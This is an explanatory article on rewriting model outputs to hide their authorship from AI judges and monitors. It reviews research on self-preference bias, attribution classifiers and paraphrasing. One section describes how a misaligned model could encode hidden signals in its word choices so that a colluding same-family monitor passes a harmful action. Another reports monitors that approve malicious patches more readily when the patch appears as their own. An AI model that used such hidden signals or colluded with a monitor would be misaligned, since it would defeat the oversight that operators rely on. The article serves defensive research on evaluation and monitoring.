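# Rewriting AI outputs to hide their authorship from AI judges and monitors

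## Model judges, monitors and the reasons to hide authorship

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting one language model's output before a second model grades or inspects it, so that the second model cannot easily tell where the text came from. Developers began to need it when they started checking language models with other language models, often closely related ones. A checker may judge text more leniently if it recognizes the text as its own. It might also, in principle, respond to a signal that the author model hid in its choice of words. Much of the appeal of rewriting is that it needs no access to the inner workings of either model, but every rewrite risks changing the meaning.

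### Judges and monitors

A *judge* is a language model that evaluates answers. Researchers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, and developers use their scores as rewards when training new models. A judge may pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison), give a single answer a number (direct assessment), or check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria (rubric-based evaluation). A *monitor* reads another model's output or actions and flags what looks harmful, such as a code patch with a security hole or an email that forwards a confidential document. A judge's errors distort rankings or training signals, and a monitor's errors may let a harmful action go ahead.

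The judge or monitor is often from the same *family* as the author, which *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on a system that maintains documentation, defines as the models of one developer. Sometimes it is the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents write code and then review their own pull requests. The reasons are mostly practical. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes domains, asks for a judge that is from a different family and at least as capable as the author, but allows that a team may have good reason to break either condition, usually cost or availability. The two conditions also conflict for a developer whose own model leads the field, because any judge that capable is likely to be from the same family.

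Anthropic, for example, has used Claude models to judge other Claude models. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the older Claude Mythos 5 judged the transcripts and was also one of the two investigators that tested the new model. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher then read the twenty that scored above a threshold. The system in *Mind the Gap* instead used three judges from three outside model families. Its developers ran a same-family judge only as a check and left its results out of their headline figures. That judge did not consistently favour the related model, and on usefulness it preferred that model's answers less often than the outside panel did.

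### A judge with a wrong answer of its own

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) uses QuALITY, a collection of English passages of about 4,200 words with multiple-choice questions and human-annotated correct answers. The example used throughout follows the same set-up. Suppose the passage is a short story and the question asks why a character leaves his village. One model reads the story, chooses option B and gives a sentence or two of reasoning. A competing model chooses option C and gives its own reasoning. The correct answer is C.

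The first model then acts as judge. In a fresh prompt, it receives the story, the question and the two answers, without their authors' names, and must reply "1" or "2" to pick the correct answer. Because judges are often swayed by the order of the answers, Mahbub and Feng ask each question twice, swapping the answers the second time, and discard the verdict if the judge picks a different answer.

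If the judge picks B, it shows *self-preference* by choosing its own answer over another's. Since C is objectively better, this is *harmful self-preference*. If the answer key had said B, the same choice would have been harmless self-preference, and a strong model will make many such choices because it is often right. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest judge in Mahbub and Feng's main pool, judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it won 66% according to the answer key. The weaker models underrated themselves.

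More recent judges show the bias even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges decide whether programs would pass particular software tests, and then ran the tests. For the programs that failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 scored about 20 and GPT-oss-120B, from the same family, about 6, while the other ten judges scored between 0.8 and 2.2. GPT-5's ratio should be treated with caution because the model makes few mistakes as a judge, so the denominator is very small. The size of the bias is also disputed more generally, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early measurements did not separate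 it from the quality of the answers.

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Experimenters measure it separately from self-preference, by showing the judge the same pair of answers and asking which one it wrote. Neither term implies that the model has any notion of itself, and a model could prefer its own answers without being able to identify them.

### The recognition hypothesis

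The idea that judges prefer their own text *because* they recognize it goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article came with a summary by a human, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-2-7b-chat each wrote another. The models were then shown pairs of summaries and asked which was better and which was their own. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option and averaged it over both orders of presentation. The averaging mattered because Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

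With prompting alone, all three models recognized their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 73.5%, while Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it had written it. The models also preferred their own summaries, and for pairs of models the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. Two models can't both have written the better summary of the same article, so quality can't explain all of that preference.

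Panickssery and colleagues then tested whether changing the models' ability to recognize their own writing would change their preference for it. Using 500 articles, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to pick out their own summary from a pair. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with the ability to recognize their own summaries. Training on one news collection had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

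This is suggestive, but the fine-tuning changed more than one thing. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether it had made the models write better summaries, which would justify preferring them. The models did not systematically favour the summaries of their fine-tuned versions, giving them an average score of 0.46, where 0.5 is indifference. The researchers also tested whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect. They trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer at random or always "1". These copies fell on the same line as the rest, which is evidence against the line being a by-product of recognition training alone.

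Training a model to recognise its own text does not settle whether recognition causes self-preference. The recognition and preference questions show the model the same kind of pair and call for the same one-digit reply, so a model heavily trained on "choose yours" might carry the habit over to "choose the better" without judging quality. Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence for the causal link, and note that they did not control for the true quality of the summaries. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) objects that a model may simply regard a certain style as good and write in it. The model would then prefer its own text and also find it easy to identify, with neither causing the other.

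Labels offer a more direct test, since an experimenter can set them at will. When Panickssery and colleagues attached false source labels to the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labeled as their own on XSUM. The false labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a clearer effect. On one of the rated dimensions, changing the label from "other" to "self" raised the mean score from 4.60 to 5.16 for text the judge had produced and from 4.52 to 5.09 for text it had not, so the score depended on the label rather than the true author. A belief about authorship can therefore change a verdict. Rewriting can help show whether judges form such a belief unprompted, from style alone, and act on it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed paraphrasing as the experiment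 to try.

### Familiarity and shared belief

Recognition has two rivals. One is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. A language model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens) ).

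If the model gave every token in the text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model judges favor their own replies. They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had picked the better of two models' replies. For each of eight judges, they measured how much more often it agreed with people who preferred its own reply than with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of cases when people preferred its reply and in 42.5% when they preferred the other. The difference,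 0.52, was the largest of the eight, and three of the weaker models had slightly negative scores. In one case, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its list by saying that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. GPT-4 was the only judge to prefer the version with the remark.

Wataoka and colleagues next sorted pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable reply, and four of the six the researchers could test did so more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, four of the six judges chose a reply at about the same rate whether or not they had written it. The researchers concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. But they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest bias, and the models they could measure were small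 open ones from 2023. A later check on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also found a preference for predictable text, but it did not compare the judges' own replies with those of others.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine newer judges with open weights, and familiarity did worse. They compared judges' own outputs with other outputs within the most predictable quarter of texts, where most of a judge's own output lies. On the software tests the ratio was still 1.48, though it should have dropped to 1 if perplexity were the full explanation. They then asked each judge whether it had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to recognize. The same split gave 1.01 and 0.78 on medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on a test of following simple instructions, so the clear separation is mainly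 in code. A quarter of all texts is also a wide range, and a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others within it. This evidence favors recognition, but not strongly enough to dismiss familiarity.

The other rival explanation is *shared belief*, in which the judge favours an answer because it agrees with the content, whatever the style. The judge in the example chose option B because of how it interpreted the story. When asked to grade, it most likely interprets the story the same way and so still favours B. Mahbub and Feng used this explanation after finding that swapping two words lowered harmful self-preference but a full paraphrase in the judge's own style raised it.

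These explanations make different predictions about rewriting. If recognition drives the bias, removing the marks by which the judge recognizes answer B, or adding them to answer C, should be enough to remove it, because a judge that cannot tell the two apart should treat B like another author's answer. If familiarity drives the bias, the judge should favour B somewhat less when B is reworded in less expected language, and favour C somewhat more when C is reworded in the judge's own style. If a model from the judge's family rewrote only one answer, that answer would gain an advantage no matter who wrote it. If shared belief drives the bias, no faithful rewrite should help, because rewording leaves B's argument unchanged. A rewrite that did change the verdict would probably have changed the argument.

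All three causes may operate at once, and then rewriting removes only part of the bias. It is also hard to tell what caused a drop in self-preference. Replacing a judge's favourite words makes a text both harder to recognize and less predictable, and a clumsy replacement also makes the text worse, so B rightly loses votes.

### Signals meant for a monitor

A second reason to rewrite outputs is that a misaligned model could use its wording to tell a cooperative monitor to let an action pass. An author model usually has several equally good ways to put a sentence. For example, it can write "large" or "big", and name two causes in either order. If the author and the monitor share a rule that gives such choices a meaning, each two-way choice can carry up to one bit without an ordinary reader noticing. Information carried this way is a *hidden signal*. Khullar and colleagues describe the wider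 concern in the literature that copies of one model might collude by not reporting actions they infer to be a copy's work. Copies also seem the most likely to share a rule for hidden signals, since a code that occurs to one might well occur to the other.

Rewriting outputs to block hidden messages is a precaution for now. Anthropic looked for encoded content in the reasoning of an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and judged it likely absent. Blocking a message also requires the rewriter to break whatever pattern carries it, which is different from hiding who wrote the text from a judge. A rewrite can remove every trace of the author's style but leave a message encoded in the order of the points, or it can destroy the message but leave the style recognizable.

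Monitors can be lenient without any coded signal, and rewriting may not address the cause. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate the same actions either in a fresh prompt, as something a user had supplied, or in the conversation, as the model's own earlier turn. The models tended to rate the actions as safer and more correct when they appeared as the model's own turn. In one setting, a monitor became five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed a planted malicious instruction. In another, the chance that a monitor rated a working patch above a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect, which fits poorly with the experiments that gave judges authorship labels. The effect was strongest when the model really had just produced the action, so some form of recognition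 may contribute. But however an action is worded, it stays in the model's own turn unless it is presented in a fresh prompt.

### The rewriting step

Reduced to its parts, the procedure runs:

author model → rewriter → judge or monitor → verdict

In the example, two models write answers about the story. The rewriter, which can be a model or an ordinary program, alters one or both. The judge receives the story, the question and the altered answers, and replies "1" or "2". The experimenter then applies that verdict to the *original* answers. With a monitor, this last step matters more because the operator allows or blocks the original action based on a report about a copy. The method therefore depends on *fidelity*, which is how well the copy preserves the facts, reasoning, certainty and quality of the original. If the author wrote that the character "probably" left out of shame and the rewriter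 dropped the "probably", the judge would grade a more confident claim than the author made.

The scheme doesn't specify which model does the rewriting. Mahbub and Feng used Llama-3.3-70B, a model outside their pool of judges, for the word swaps so that the text wouldn't favor any judge. They used the judge itself for the paraphrasing because they wanted both answers in its style. The choice needs more care when the goal is to remove a hidden signal, because a rewriter from the author's model family might decode the signal and preserve it.

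It also leaves open which texts to rewrite. Rewriting only the judge's own answer targets the bias directly, but the operator must know which answer that is, and any damage from the rewrite puts only that answer at a disadvantage. Rewriting both answers is fairer, but it could damage either one. Monitors usually don't raise this question because they read a single text.

Rewriting methods differ in how much of the text they change. *Synonym replacement* swaps a few words for others with the same meaning. *Style normalization* puts all texts into one standard format and style. A full paraphrase rewords everything, and in *judge paraphrasing* the judge rewords the competitor's answer so that both answers sound like the judge. Swapping two words can hardly misstate an argument, but it leaves nearly all of the author's text in place. A full paraphrase replaces most of the wording, but each rewritten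 sentence may lose a qualifier such as "probably".

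## What identifies a model's text, and how much rewriting removes

Rewording a text doesn't necessarily hide which model wrote it. To measure how much identifying information remains, researchers have mostly used *attribution classifiers*, programs trained to identify which model wrote a text. If a classifier still predicts the right model after a rewrite, the rewrite has left some of that information in the text.

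### How an attribution classifier works

To build a classifier, researchers send the same prompts to several models and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train the classifier on most of the answers and test it on the rest. Since every model answers the same prompts, the topic alone doesn't identify the author. With five models, random guessing is right 20% of the time, so higher accuracy means the models' texts differ in some way the classifier can detect.

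A simple classifier first turns an answer into a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the number of headings, the average sentence length or how often "overall" occurs. For each candidate model k it then adds up the numbers, each with its own weight, and converts the totals into probabilities:

scoreₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

P(model k | text) = exp(scoreₖ) / Σₘ exp(scoreₘ)

This is *logistic regression*. Training adjusts the weights w and the constants b until the true author usually gets the highest probability. The weights are easy to inspect. A large positive weight on "certainly" for one model means the word counts as evidence for that model.

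For vocabulary, the numbers usually come from a formula called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that few answers contain. In one common version, a word that occurs f times in an answer, and at least once in n of the N answers, gets the value

(1 + log f) × (1 + log(N/n)).

The same formula works for pairs of words and for short strings of characters, which capture word endings and punctuation habits.

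More powerful classifiers start from an *embedding model*, a language model that converts a passage into a list of numbers. Researchers fine-tune it on the labeled answers, and it learns the cues during training. This is usually more accurate but doesn't reveal what the cues are, so researchers delete one kind of cue at a time and measure how far accuracy drops.

### From layout to content

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which of five 2024 chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written an answer. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained an embedding-based classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, where chance was 20%. When the researchers varied one model's sampling settings,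 a classifier could barely tell the resulting answers apart, so the differences come from the models rather than the settings.

The most visible cue is formatting. The researchers kept only the marks for bold, italics, headers, lists and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". A classifier given only this formatting reached 73.1% accuracy. Claude, for instance, wrote answers with no bold text or headers more often than the other models did. A classifier can also identify models without relying on formatting. When the researchers asked four small open-weight models to answer in plain text, accuracy on those models dropped only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

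Opening phrases are nearly as revealing. A classifier that saw only the first token of each answer was right about half the time. GPT-4o often began with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude tended to refer to the prompt with a phrase such as "based on the text". In the running example, an answer that begins "Based on the passage, he leaves because" may be identifiable before it names an option.

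Word frequencies are better evidence of which model wrote a text than either. After Sun and colleagues removed all punctuation and formatting, accuracy was still 95.1%. When they then shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier trained on the shuffled text was 88.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 39.1% only when they shuffled the letters. Much of the evidence is in very ordinary words. GPT-4o often used "such as" and "overall", and Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models did. Replacing two words with synonyms barely changes these frequencies, and someone choosing which two to replace would be unlikely to pick "the".

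Shuffling also destroys sentence structure, so the drop from 95.1% to 88.9% roughly shows how much word order adds once a classifier has the words. It adds little, but structure is informative by itself. Researchers usually measure structure by labelling each word with its part of speech and counting the sequences, for example how often two adjectives precede a noun. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) combined such counts with measures of vocabulary range and the share of pronouns, modal verbs and connectives. Using only these features, a classifier identified which of eight models wrote a text in 60.72% of cases, against a chance level of 12.5%.

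The last layer is content, meaning which points an answer makes, in what order, and at what length. Classifiers can't measure it cleanly. Embeddings place texts of similar meaning near each other, but they also respond to wording. Sun and colleagues tried to isolate content by having GPT-4o mini rewrite every answer, then training new classifiers on the rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. It dropped to 58.1% after each answer was summarized in one paragraph, which is still nearly three times chance.

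Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning does more to identify the author than exact word choice. The translation result is good evidence that the cues aren't limited to English vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they all come from meaning. The one-line instruction asked the rewriter only to paraphrase and keep the meaning, so the rewriter could have kept the headings, lists, sentence order and length. The one-paragraph summary removed much of both the layout and the content, so that result can't separate their effects either.

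### Stripping and paraphrasing step by step

In a newer and finer test, Modarres and colleagues took one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and had each answer 799 mostly open-ended prompts. They sorted the cues into four groups. The *behavioural* features are 25 counts of things such as length, headings, lists and punctuation marks. The *stylometric* features are the measures of grammar and vocabulary range described above. The *lexical* features are TF-IDF values for words, word pairs and character strings, and the *semantic* features are an embedding of the whole answer. They then fitted a logistic regression to each group alone and to all four combined.

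The researchers first cut words from both ends of each answer (15 from each end if it was longer than 50 words), which removes stock openings and closings. They then also removed the formatting, and finally all capitalization, punctuation, symbols and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the raw answers, changing either about a third of the sentences or the whole text. The heaviest treatment applied all the removals to the fully paraphrased text.

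| Version of the answer | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.42% | 60.72% | 80.07% | 66.04% | 81.41% |
| Ends cut off | 48.78% | 58.93% | 76.27% | 60.81% | 76.14% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.88% | 56.34% | 72.48% | 56.23% | 71.86% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.59% | 49.62% | 67.76% | 50.94% | 67.04% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.86% | 58.20% | 74.42% | 63.69% | 77.85% |
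| Everything paraphrased | 48.12% | 53.32% | 68.18% | 57.81% | 71.86% |
| Everything paraphrased, then stripped | 23.08% | 41.79% | 53.94% | 41.90% | 55.87% |

With all features combined, accuracy fell from 81.41% on the raw text to 67.04% after stripping and 71.86% after a full paraphrase. Both together brought it to 55.87%. Since guessing would give 12.5%, the fair comparison is between the margins above chance:

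raw text: 81.41 − 12.5 = 68.91 points

paraphrased and stripped: 55.87 − 12.5 = 43.37 points

43.37 / 68.91 ≈ 0.63

About 63% of the above-chance accuracy survives the heaviest treatment, compared with 79% after stripping alone and 86% after paraphrasing alone. If each treatment removed its share independently, about 68% would survive both. That is close to the observed 63%, so the two seem to remove largely different cues. These percentages don't measure how much information survives, because a classifier only has to rank the true author first and can lose a good deal of evidence before its top-ranked author changes.

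Deleting punctuation and trimming the ends of the text hid its authorship better than rewording every sentence did. The paraphraser's instructions explain much of this difference. Modarres and colleagues told it to preserve the tone, the level of formality and the broad organization of paragraphs and lists, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. The behavioural features therefore survived paraphrasing almost intact, at 48.12%, and dropped to 23.08% only when the researchers also stripped the paraphrased text. Some of what Sun and colleagues attributed to meaning was probably layout that their rewriter had also kept. Combining style normalization with paraphrasing would hide an author better than either method alone, because each removes features that the other leaves in place.

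Lexical features survive rewriting best. After the heaviest treatment, they alone reached 53.94% accuracy, nearly as much as all the features combined. A faithful paraphraser has to keep names, numbers and technical terms, and it can only reword the points the author chose to make, so the vocabulary that survives partly reflects content. The semantic features also capture more than meaning. Their accuracy fell by 15 points when the researchers only trimmed and stripped the text, which left most of the meaning intact.

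These averages come from fairly long answers to fairly open prompts, whereas the story example is a short answer to a narrow question. After the heaviest treatment, a classifier given only 50 words from the beginning or middle of an answer was right about 22% of the time, and one given the last 50 words about 27%. An answer of a sentence or two gives it no more text than that. Accuracy also depends on the task. In a separate test on unaltered text, with classifiers trained on other sets of prompts, accuracy was 95.31% for arguments and advice, but 39.38% when the models had to combine supplied notes and 35.94% when they had to rewrite a supplied passage. A question about a given story, with the possible answers listed, also leaves a model little room to write distinctively. The low accuracy on rewritten passages suggests that a rewriter probably adds little identifiable style of its own.

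A judge comparing two answers can use the differences between them, unlike a classifier that reads one answer at a time. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one, leaving only how each answer differed from the others. This raised the embedding's accuracy from 66.04% to 83.75% on raw text and from 41.90% to 59.39% after the heaviest treatment. A pairwise judge sees one other answer instead of seven, but the contrast should help it in the same way. Consistent with this, Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognized their own summaries better in pairs than one at a time.

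### Models of the same family

A judge often comes from the same family as the model whose text it judges, and models in the same family are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues tested pairs of Llama models, where chance is 50%. Combined accuracy on raw text ranged from 61.39% for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 to 72.09% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Writing generally differed more between generations than between sizes. Sun and colleagues got a similar result with four sizes of Qwen2.5. Their classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, where chance is 25%.

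Rewriting removes more of the small differences between models in the same family than of the differences between families. In the runs that Modarres and colleagues carried through every treatment, accuracy in telling the two Llama 3.1 sizes apart fell from 62.14% to 54.69%, and accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B against Llama 4 Maverick fell from 70.71% to 59.89%. These pairs kept 39% and 48% of their original margin above chance, compared with 63% for models from different families. A rewrite may therefore hide which Llama model wrote a text before it hides that a Llama model wrote it, which is a poor outcome if judges favour their whole family.

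Models can also write alike because they were trained on the same data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different developers on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance was 50%. But training one model on another's output (*distillation*) doesn't always erase the difference between them. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller "student" models with the larger models they descended from and could tell the models in each pair apart with 74.56%, 77.94% and 99.62% accuracy.

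### Paraphrasing more than once

Further paraphrasing might remove what a single paraphrase leaves behind. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) tested five stages of rewriting on research ideas from humans and a language model. The human ideas came from 846 computer science papers. For each paper, the language model received only the research problem and proposed its own solution. In the first stage, a model summarized both ideas in three paragraphs. In each later stage, it rewrote the previous version in one of four ways: a general paraphrase, a simple version for non-experts, a brief summary or a detailed technical account.

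The researchers then trained classifiers to detect whether an idea came from a person or a model. They measured performance by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Guessing would score about 50 on this balanced data. Scores fell by an average of 25.4% between the first stage and the fifth. The best classifier's score went from 92.3 to 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2, with most of the loss in the second and third stages. Versions written for non-experts were the hardest to classify, presumably because they drop the technical vocabulary.

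Repeated rewriting can weaken evidence of origin. However, the numbers don't apply directly to models judging models, since the task was to distinguish people from models, not one model from another. The first stage was already a summary, so 92.3 isn't a score for untouched text. In three of the four rewriting styles, including the one called general paraphrasing, the model was told to extract only the main idea. Each pass could therefore remove content, and some of the "signature" that disappeared may have been the substance of the idea. An operator who has to apply the verdict to the original answer needs a rewrite that keeps that substance.

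### What a classifier can show about a judge

All these classifiers were trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled examples of each candidate's writing, which a judge normally lacks. Sun and colleagues even trained on examples that had gone through the same rewriter as the test texts. Their 91.4% accuracy after paraphrasing shows that identifying information remains in the text, but a judge without such training might not notice it.

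*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) shows how much a classifier's training matters. Armstrong generated texts about financial risk with seven models, so chance accuracy was about 14%, and trained a word-based classifier on the original versions only. It identified the source model for 98.7% of the original texts, but for only 53.1% after a model from another family paraphrased them. Accuracy fell to 29.0% when the rewriter instead imitated the style of the risk sections in company filings, which is close to style normalization.

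Armstrong also trained a classifier on character strings. Trained only on original texts, it scored 51.0% on paraphrases and 49.0% on restyled texts. When he added examples of the rewrites to the training data, the same kind of classifier scored 99.8% and 99.3%. Training on other kinds of rewriting was often enough to identify the author. A classifier that had seen the other three kinds but no restyled text still got 83.4% of the restyled texts right. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the narrow subject and the large training set, and they are well above what Modarres and colleagues found on varied prompts.

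A classifier can be confident even when it attributes a text to the wrong model. Armstrong let a classifier decline to answer when several authors seemed plausible. It usually declined on paraphrased text, but it confidently named a single wrong model for about 41% of the restyled texts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that rewriting aimed at a chosen model can redirect attribution to that model. A judge could likewise mistake a competitor's reworded answer for its own.

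Classifiers also become less accurate when the models they identify are updated. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retested the method of Sun and colleagues on five model families. It scored 99.56% on the model versions and kinds of text it had trained on, 71.98% on later versions from the same families, and 65.27% when the kind of text changed too. None of these texts had been rewritten. A drop in accuracy after rewriting could therefore mean that the traces of the original model are gone, or only that this classifier can no longer detect them.

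Untrained judges now do much better than Panickssery and colleagues found. The modest recognition rates in that earlier work had, until recently, made it reasonable to expect an untrained judge to do far worse than any of these programs. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges of stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 developers. Some of the judges were also among the 34. Each judge saw one text at a time and had to say which model had written it, without a list of candidates or any sample texts. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 97.8%, Gemini 4 Argon in 97.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 58.8%. None of the five did better than about 35% on texts from the other eight developers.

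In their explanations, these models cited features from the same layers that classifiers use. They associated Gemini with stacked adjectives and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks, GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and" in lists, and Claude with spaces around dashes and quiet endings. A model's explanation may not reflect what led to its answer, but different models described each developer's style in broadly similar ways.

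However, the models recognized the family and almost never the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the right version for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A current judge that favours text it recognizes would therefore probably favour text by other models in its family as well as its own. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, so a Claude judge that relied on recognition could give these models' answers the same advantage as another Claude model's. Desai and colleagues consider these attributions consistent with reports that the Chinese models' developers had trained models on Claude's output.

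Desai and colleagues did not rewrite the AI texts, so their figures show only how identifiable those texts were before any rewriting. They did have Argon paraphrase texts by people, with instructions to make the author harder to identify. On a set of private peer reviews, the share for which Opus 5.5 or Argon named the right person fell from about 41% to about 15%. On published stories, Argon's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. For 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the right person 32 times before rewriting and an average of 27.5 times after. Subject matter and plot survive a paraphrase and can be enough to identify a well-known author. It is less clear whether the same holds for models, which write about whatever a user asks.

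Also, a model that can identify an author on request may not do so while grading. The models in this experiment had instructions to look for signs of authorship, list them and weigh them, but a judge has instructions to find the better answer and may never consider who wrote it. Even if it forms an impression of the author, that impression may not affect its verdict. Attribution accuracy doesn't show whether either happens, so experimenters have to edit the answers and then test the judge itself.

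## Changing a few words before judging

Replacing two words in an answer can change a judge's verdict, even though it would barely affect an attribution classifier. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model swap two words in a judge's own answer for synonyms, and the judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. The improvement was between 3 and 7 percentage points in the four judges with exact figures. In two of those four, the judge's ability to pick out its own answer fell by much less. It is therefore uncertain whether the edit works by hiding authorship, as intended.

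### How the experiment finds harmful cases

The test needs questions that have a definite answer but that models often get wrong. Mahbub and Feng took theirs from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of questions about long passages. People read each passage in full before writing or checking questions about it. Annotators under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is often not enough. Careful readers scored 93.5%, while the models of the time scored 55.4%. Since even careful readers sometimes disagree with the answer key, a few answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

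Mahbub and Feng built their comparisons in four steps:

1. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered the 2,086 questions in the validation set, choosing one of four options and giving a short reason.
2. For every pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that exactly one of the two had answered correctly.
3. Every model judged the remaining pairs, including those that contained its own answer, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.
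4. From the pairs that contained the judge's own answer, they singled out those in which that answer was wrong.

These last pairs are the *harmful cases*. In the running example, the judge that chose option B now has to choose between B and the correct answer, C. Only two verdicts are possible, so

rate of harmful self-preference = 100% − accuracy on harmful cases.

A judge that is right in 27% of harmful cases prefers its own wrong answer in the other 73%.

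The three larger models had the most trouble here relative to their general ability. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout, both overall and across all pairs that contained its own answers, but it did worse than both Llama 4 models on harmful cases.

A judge may score low on harmful cases without being biased, because these cases consist only of questions it has already got wrong and may find too hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* later reran the set-up with a control group to separate bias from difficulty. Comparing verdicts before and after an edit largely avoids the problem, since the question is equally hard both times.

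### The intuition from machine-text detection

The idea that two words might matter comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from the observation that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Human text doesn't sit on such a peak, and a small change may raise or lower its probability. For a passage x and slightly altered copies x̃, the detector computes

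d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. A large d suggests that the model wrote the passage. To make the copies, Mitchell and colleagues masked random two-word stretches until 15% of the words were gone and had a second model fill the gaps. They repeated this 100 times and averaged. On news articles by five models, the detector ranked a random machine-written article above a random human one in 95% to 99% of comparisons.

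Mahbub and Feng reasoned that a judge might recognize its own answers by a similar sensitivity. If so, two unexpected words could be enough to keep a model from recognizing its own answer, while having little effect on other models.

The analogy is loose. The detector compares a passage with 100 altered copies, whereas the judge sees only the edited answer. Mitchell and colleagues also distinguished machine text from human text, which is easier than distinguishing one model's text from another's. Their detector still ranked machine text above human text more than 80% of the time after they had replaced nearly a quarter of the words, but changing two words in a thirty-word reason replaces only about 7%. Mahbub and Feng use the detection result as motivation and do not test whether judges do anything similar.

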